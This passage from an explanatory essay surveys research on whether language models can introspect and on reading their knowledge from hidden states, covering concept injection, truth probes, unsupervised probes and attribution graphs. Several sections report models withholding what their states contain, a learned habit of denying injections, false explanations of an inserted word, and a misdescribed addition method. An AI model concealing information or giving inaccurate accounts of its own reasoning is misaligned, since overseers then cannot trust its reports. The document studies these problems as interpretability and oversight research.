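3. The dependence is internal. A model that infers its state by reading its own earlier replies fails.
4. The model registers the state before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have noticed nothing.

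Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models by inserting concepts into their hidden states. To get a vector for the concept of bread, for example, he recorded the hidden state after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

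Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections produced no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they didn't simply make it agree more. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18 percent of the injections, so it didn't seem to be claiming detections just as an excuse to mention the concept.

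How often the model detected an injected concept depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. In other trials the model denied detecting anything, but the concept still appeared in its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

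A "yes" in this experiment is therefore much better evidence than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in half the trials, and the model detects a fifth of the injections and never gives a false alarm. A "yes" then raises the probability of an injection from 50 to 100 percent, while a "no" lowers it only to 44 percent (0.4/0.9).

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the bread vector before the word, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why. The explanation was false, but the change in its answer shows that the model's judgement depended on its earlier hidden states as well as on the text.

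*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in open models, including Gemma 3 27B. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 published versions from several stages of its training. The ability appeared after a stage in which the model was trained to prefer one of two replies to the other, but not after training on good replies alone.

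The researchers then removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states associated with refusing requests. At one injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model had information about its state that it wasn't reporting, and most of its original "no" answers to real injections were evidently a habit of denial learned in the later training.

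### Whether this is self-monitoring

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model might detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in its internal states. To separate the two, they added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were "injected thought" and "no intervention", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B also labelled some of these prompts as injections. This forced choice may be unfair to the models, since neither label described what had happened.

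The researchers then offered a third choice, a manipulated prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often. Gemma mostly reported no intervention and also failed to tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. This is stronger evidence that these models can't identify where an anomaly comes from, but a model could notice an anomaly without knowing its source. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models in Lindsey's study, because outsiders have no access to their hidden states. Lindsey found that Claude models could often name an injected concept and also copy out the sentence they were reading, so they didn't simply mistake the injection for text.

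Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels calculated from their own hidden states. The models could have predicted many of these labels without monitoring their hidden states, because the labels corresponded to something in the text, such as whether a sentence described an unethical act. When the researchers shuffled the labels before fitting the probe that defined them, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input words did about as well as the models.

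Singh and colleagues' deeper objection would apply even if models passed all these tests. A language model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore reserve the word for a second-order process, one that is about another of the system's own computations. They think behaviour alone can't show that a model has such a process, and that researchers need to find a separate mechanism. The circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is a first step, but they point out that it could equally be a general anomaly detector. Lindsey accepts that he has only indirect evidence for his own fourth condition.

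This standard is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. A fuel gauge has no second-order process, but drivers rely on it because its reading depends on how much fuel is in the tank.

### Private signs of a right answer

Knowing whether an answer is right is more useful to a checker than spotting an injected concept. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answers are right that other models' hidden states lack. They gave the same questions to three small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They then trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly. For Llama, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's own hidden states and others on those of the other models. All the probes used the hidden state at the end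 of the question, before any answer.

Over all the questions, Llama's own states predicted its success little or no better than Gemma's did. This does not settle whether models have private information about their own success, because the two models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. A probe that detected only whether Gemma would succeed would therefore predict Llama's success quite well.

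Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For facts, probes on a model's own states beat the best outside probe by about 5 percent in AUC, consistently across three sets of questions and all three models. For mathematics there was still no advantage. This may be because models differ in which facts they have stored and can retrieve, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematical problem from its text.

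Choosing these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own model's success now pushes it toward the wrong prediction. The 5 percent figure may therefore overstate how much private information each model has. But the same selection produced no gap in mathematics, so it can't be the whole explanation. Adding a model with 32 billion weights did not change the overall pattern.

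The models weren't asked how sure they were. A probe can find a sign of success that a model never uses when it states its confidence, much as Gemma had information about injections that it didn't report.

### When to rely on a self-report

A confidence figure can be good evidence even if it involves no introspection. The hospital's table would be just as useful if the model based its confidence entirely on how unusual the symptoms looked. But the hospital needs a record of similar cases with known outcomes, and that record stops applying if the patients change or the company replaces the model. Without such a record, "90 percent sure" is weak evidence, especially on questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

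A checker can test whether a model's self-report adds anything by having a second model predict when the first will be right. If the second predicts just as well, the first model's confidence probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. This would be unsurprising in mathematics. For factual questions, it makes more sense to ask the model that gave the answer, although that model's advantage was small and was found in its hidden states, so it may not appear in its replies. Agreement between the two models shouldn't reassure the checker much, because models often fail on the same questions.

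A model's explanation of how it reached an answer deserves less trust than its confidence in that answer. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do a calculation. Even when Opus 4.1 correctly named an injected concept, he couldn't verify its descriptions of what the injection felt like. There are usually no known answers to compare such claims with, so a checker can't measure how often they are right.

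A denial is even weaker evidence if training has encouraged it or the model has something to gain by it. If Claude were asked whether it had read the Copenhagen team's unpublished work on enzymes before its own search, a "no" would hardly help settle the dispute, because noticing a concept that researchers have just injected is very different from knowing which texts shaped one's weights.

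## Reading knowledge from a system's internal states

Anyone who can see a model's hidden states can check a claim about its knowledge without relying on its answers or self-reports. The usual tool is a truth probe, which predicts from a hidden state whether a statement is true. If such a probe worked on any statement, a checker could detect that a model has the right diagnosis even when it prints the wrong one. Probes often score well, but they can do so without detecting anything that deserves to be called knowledge.

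### Training and testing a truth probe

In the simplest test, researchers fit a probe on some labelled statements and try it on others. A stricter test uses statements on several topics, with roughly equal numbers of true and false ones. Researchers fit the probe on every topic except one, test it on the topic left out, then repeat with a different topic left out. They usually read the hidden state at the end of the statement, because earlier positions have no information about the words that follow. They then compare the probe's score with the scores of simpler methods on the same statements.

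Azaria and Mitchell, whose probe failed on negated sentences, used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the procedure on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Their probes classified about 69 to 88 percent of statements correctly when tested on one of the six topics that had been left out of training.

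Leaving a topic out of the training set stops a probe from succeeding by learning facts about particular cities or animals, but the probe can still rely on some other property that correlates with truth across all the topics. Nearly all the training statements were positive, and the probes were probably responding to whether the words belonged together. Such a probe would be as likely to classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true as "The earth orbits the sun." Levinstein and Herrmann then added the positive scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose from 37–41 percent to only 53–60 percent.

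Statements that researchers write may also differ from those a model produces. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic test sets, some from models' own answers. They confirmed earlier findings only in part and had difficulty getting probes to work on model-generated text. A checker who plans to use a probe on a model's diagnoses should therefore test the probe on diagnoses from that model.

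### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can learn a task from its training labels alone. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label everywhere the word appeared. ELMo's training could not have taught it these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

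| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum for each label) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its score of 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

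*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task, so the best possible method is memorisation. Selectivity shows how prone a probe is to memorising, but a truth probe may take some other shortcut, and the control has to test for that one. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than the control probes, by an average of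 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another control is to predict the same labels from the visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer to predict whether the answer would be right. A probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text and 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But a fine-tuned language model predicted better than these two baselines from the same text, and the probe did not beat every such model. If the text baseline is weak, a probe can therefore appear to find information that is not in the text.

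Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a more extreme example. They asked small models to write the conclusion of an argument, then predicted which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten features of the written answer, including its length and completeness, gave an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the hidden states gave 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize as wrong from the text alone.

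The remaining control is for the model's own output probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict how large a model's error would be on the next token. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the error was 0.51, but it fell to 0.29 after he controlled for the probability of the model's top token and the size of the hidden state. Across 14 models, such controls removed 60 percent of the signal on average. The remaining signal could still be useful. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20 percent of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that the model's output confidence had missed. Some models had very little signal left, including Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, but a Llama model with 1 billion weights still had it. Carmichael measured errors in predicting text,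 not false statements, so the figures may differ for truth probes.

### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the hidden states contain information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own mistaken view. A probe is in the forecaster's position because it is trained to match the labels using any information in the hidden states that predicts them.

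Hidden states can contain unused information, as when "Texas" was readable in the Dallas prompt at a position that no longer affected the answer. If a state contains the words of a statement, a powerful enough probe could in principle extract anything that can be computed from those words. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern in a network represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe tests the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the state and checking whether the answer changes, as *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) did by moving hidden states towards those typical of a different answer.

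### A probe trained without labels

Training a truth probe usually requires statements already known to be true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement. "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question, so they searched the model's hidden states for a pattern that obeys this logical rule.

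For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the hidden state for each. These two states differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, the researchers subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No". A probe then turned each state into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

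consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second penalty pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. The second penalty isn't enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
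|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same penalty. A probe that got every question backwards would therefore look perfect in training, and researchers need another way to decide which end of the scale means "true". In their main tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

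Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the models' own answers. The models' figure rose to 67.2 percent when the researchers moved the cut-off so that each model chose its two answers equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage further mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of the probe on its hidden states rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is consistent with the probe reading what the model knew rather than what it was about to say.

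### Other features that pass the same test

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both penalties. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be something as irrelevant as having an even number of words. Now take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Its penalties are:

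consistency penalty = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence penalty = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

The second is zero because one of the two numbers is always 0. The proof shows that such probes exist. It does not show that training would find them, or that a simple probe could compute every such property from the hidden states.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views but not her opinion of each text,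 and almost half of the probes still learned to predict that opinion for texts about companies.

Methods that only looked for the largest differences among the hidden states often found the same features as the probes. This suggests that the two penalties contributed little to the result, and that the probes picked up whatever feature was most prominent. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, that feature often corresponded to the right answer.

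Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts and their negations. The probes had very low penalties but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. At the last layer, they gave positive sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had learned to detect the word "not". This happened even though subtracting the averages should have prevented it.

A better way of subtracting might fix that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency could never single out truth. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 whether the claim is "the sentence is true" or "the sentence is true and commonly believed". The second example is a little weaker than it seems, because an obscure truth isn't commonly believed and its negation isn't true. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore give both sentences 0 and incur a large consistency penalty,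 unless it treated negated sentences differently, which the experiment shows is possible. A probe for what most people believe wouldn't need to do that on questions where most people have a view. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to face a similar problem, because a model may represent what some character believes in much the same way as what it knows.

### Answers that a model never gives

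Several researchers have claimed that models know more than their answers show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this claim into a measurement. They take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

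K is the AUC calculated within a single question. The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, such as a probe on the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K over many facts than any external score.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for five of the candidate answers, all from Gemma 2 9B. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

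| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 (lowest) | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/6 = 1 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranks two pairs correctly, because "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of the incorrect answers. P(True) ranks three pairs correctly, not counting the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranks all six correctly.

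Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. To stop the probe from learning the facts in training, they made sure that no person, company or work appeared in both its training and test questions. The probe gave a higher K than every external score they tried, in all three models and for all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, which would mean the probe ranked 70 percent of pairs correctly if the best external score ranked 50 percent correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent.

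On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. "Volvo Buses" was one of these answers. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows such answers perfectly but can't generate them.

This is knowledge in a limited sense, since the model can only recognise the answer after someone else has supplied it. The model's usual answers were 21.2 percent accurate, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The measure also ignores related facts, so a model could have a K of 1 for the Volvo question without being able to say what kind of vehicle a B58 is.

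### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the model's logits. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two things swapped. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent.

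The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each structure in turn. The probe's AUC was 0.96. The logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no probe or training, had an AUC of 0.89, so the probe's score is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems on its own.

The model always answered YES because every margin was above zero. In an invented example, two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.1. The margins rank all four correctly, but a model that answers YES to anything above zero will answer YES to all four. In the actual data, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off to about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. They again chose the cut-off without using the structure they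 tested it on.

| Number of weights | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one for a different reason: 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped the smallest model about as much as the new cut-off did, and in much the same way. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero, while the order of the margins stayed fairly similar.

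When a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the probe with the margin leads to one of three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the probe | AUC of the margin | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | Moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | Using the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | Nothing, because there is no verdict to recover |

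The small model was mostly miscalibrated, and concealment accounted for the remaining 0.08 in AUC. The diagnosis "absent" is provisional, because a linear probe could miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

A probe could also detect many of the invalid conclusions because they sounded implausible. With the premises removed, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, so much of the 0.96 did not come from checking the argument. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, the AUC fell from 0.92 with the premises to 0.59 without them, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises.

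To remove plausibility altogether, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct end of another ant's path, so the position alone gave no clue to the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5. The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. On paths of four to six moves, they scored 0.54 and 0.58, so there was almost nothing to find. The low score on the longer paths shows that a probe doesn't score high whenever a model's answers are useless.

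That last result counts against the simple version of the threshold explanation. On the short paths, the margin beat guessing by less than half as much as the probe did, so most of what the probe could read was missing from the output. A new cut-off also can't help when the margins are in the wrong order. When Villuri and colleagues asked the model with 4 billion weights to reply with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, one version of the prompt gave a margin with an AUC of 0.03, which means it ordered the cases almost exactly backwards.

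The threshold explanation partly fits Burns and colleagues' results, since moving the cut-off accounted for 4.4 of the 8.4 points by which their probes beat the models' plain answers. But it can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K depends only on the order of the candidates, which stays the same wherever the cut-off is, and they had already compared their probe with scores based on the output probabilities. The two studies also tested different abilities, checking an argument given in the prompt and recalling obscure facts from the weights, and more may be hidden in the second case. Ranking Gekhman and colleagues' candidates by the margin between "True" and "False" would be a direct test, though P(True) is already so close to that margin that the gap would probably remain.

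The margin is worth calculating before training a probe, because it requires only the logits and may show that a model has useful information about a yes-or-no question. But the corrected cut-off doesn't transfer reliably to other prompts. When the researchers reused it with different wordings of the question, accuracy ranged from 63 to 83 percent.

### Recall or truth

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting whether the model remembered anything at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, it has made something up. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it has drawn on a real association between Obama and the city. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that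 Obama studied in Chicago, is a mistake of the same kind. He worked there, but went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

The researchers sorted the errors by blocking attention to the name in the question and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors on about 12,300 questions.

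Probes on Llama's last hidden state separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. The probability of the answer separated correct answers from associated errors no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. Training the model to decline questions that led to errors had similar limits. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33 percent of new ones.

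Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The qualifier "mainly" is needed because 0.69 is clearly better than guessing. Part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how the researchers chose the errors, although they also found the similarity in parts of the computation they didn't use for sorting. Most of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe could have a high average score and still miss many associated errors. These errors were most common on well-known subjects, which people probably ask about most.

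The finding is less of a problem for someone who wants to know what a model believes. If Llama is simply mistaken about Obama's birthplace, a probe that read its beliefs accurately would mark "Chicago" as true. A checker could test whether Llama is mistaken by using the probe to score "Honolulu" and "Chicago" as answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did with Volvo and BMW. If Honolulu scores higher, the hidden states contain information that favours the right answer, even though the model printed the wrong one. If Chicago scores higher, the model has probably learned the wrong city, and a checker who doesn't know where Obama was born will have to look it up.

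## Tracing how an answer is produced

Even if a probe shows that Llama's hidden states favour "Honolulu" over "Chicago", the model may not be using that information. Researchers can test whether it is with a causal intervention, in which they remove or strengthen part of a hidden state, or replace it with the matching part from another prompt, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California.

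Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so the experiment also needs a control, such as a change of the same size in a random direction. If only the targeted change alters the answer, and does so as the researchers predicted, the model was probably using the information they changed.

### Features and steering

A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that represents a concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

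Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answered that it was an AI and had none, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. It shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature normally does, because the model never reaches ten times the maximum on its own. Suppressing a feature that is already active is a better test of what the model relies on.

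### Attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure. To find one, researchers need to know which features affect which others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For each prompt, they worked as follows:

1. They used a replacement model, trained to imitate Claude's feed-forward parts with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
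2. They copied Claude's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up for any remaining difference between the two models. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They dropped the small contributions and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or strengthened these groups in Claude itself, and checked whether the effects matched.

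*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the resulting diagram an attribution graph. The contributions in step 3 can be added together. In an invented example, a feature for a disease receives 1.2 from "pregnant", 0.8 from "high blood pressure" and 0.1 from "headache", a total of 2.1. According to the graph, suppressing "pregnant" would reduce the total to 0.9. Step 5 is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output in a different way from Claude.

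For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another straight from Dallas to Austin, so Claude both worked out the answer and remembered it. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals.

### A diagnosis

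Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention.

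The patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, and these activated features for its other signs, including the answer, "visual disturbances." If Claude had only learned that this phrase often appears in texts near the words in the prompt, the graph would have connected the symptoms directly to the answer. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active, but more weakly.

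When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that Claude's original answer depended on a representation of preeclampsia. If suppressing the features had merely damaged the model, the new answer would be unlikely to fit the alternative diagnosis so well.

The experiment shows less about how Claude arrived at preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. A doctor might weigh the evidence this way, but so might a model that had only learned to associate "pregnant" and "high blood pressure" with the disease, just as a model might arrive at Addison's disease from an exam writer's pairing. To separate these explanations, a checker could change the liver results and see whether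 the preeclampsia features responded.

The case was also simple, with textbook symptoms. In another case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude was comparing the two conditions. They found that Claude often used several shortcuts at once, some more medically sound than others.

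### Addition on a circle

Intervening on how a model reaches one diagnosis provides little evidence about how it diagnoses other diseases. Finding a circuit for a general procedure would support a broader claim. The best-known example is in a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113.

Networks like this one first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. After much more training, they begin to get the new ones right, a change researchers call grokking. Queloz and Beckmann explain that researchers discovered it by accident when someone left a network training over a holiday. The network had become simpler inside, because a compact circuit had replaced the memorised answers.

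Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how the circuit functions. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so going past a full turn produces the remainder automatically. For inputs a and b, each possible answer c gets a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the speed of the circle, meaning the number of full turns it makes as the input goes from 0 to 113. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. On a slow circle, though, the right answer's neighbours score almost as high. A fast circle separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some numbers further away. The network therefore uses several circles and adds their scores.

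Take 100 + 50, which leaves a remainder of 37, and two circles with invented speeds of 1 and 20.

| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 38 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 43 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 54 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Neither circle alone clearly separates 37 from every other answer, but together they put it at least 0.13 ahead. The network can use this procedure without having seen 100 + 50 before. Someone who found this circuit and confirmed that it controlled the answers would have good reason to trust the network on new pairs.

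Larger models have similar circuits. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 to 6, June's number, to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to add months on a circle with twelve positions, since it has such a circle for representing months.

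### What Claude did and what it described

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes, a method few people would use. One route estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but the graph for this longer conversation instead showed the same two routes as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while the ability to add develops separately as training adjusts the weights. A teacher who marked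 Claude's explanation would have learned that it could describe the schoolbook method, but not how it had reached 95.

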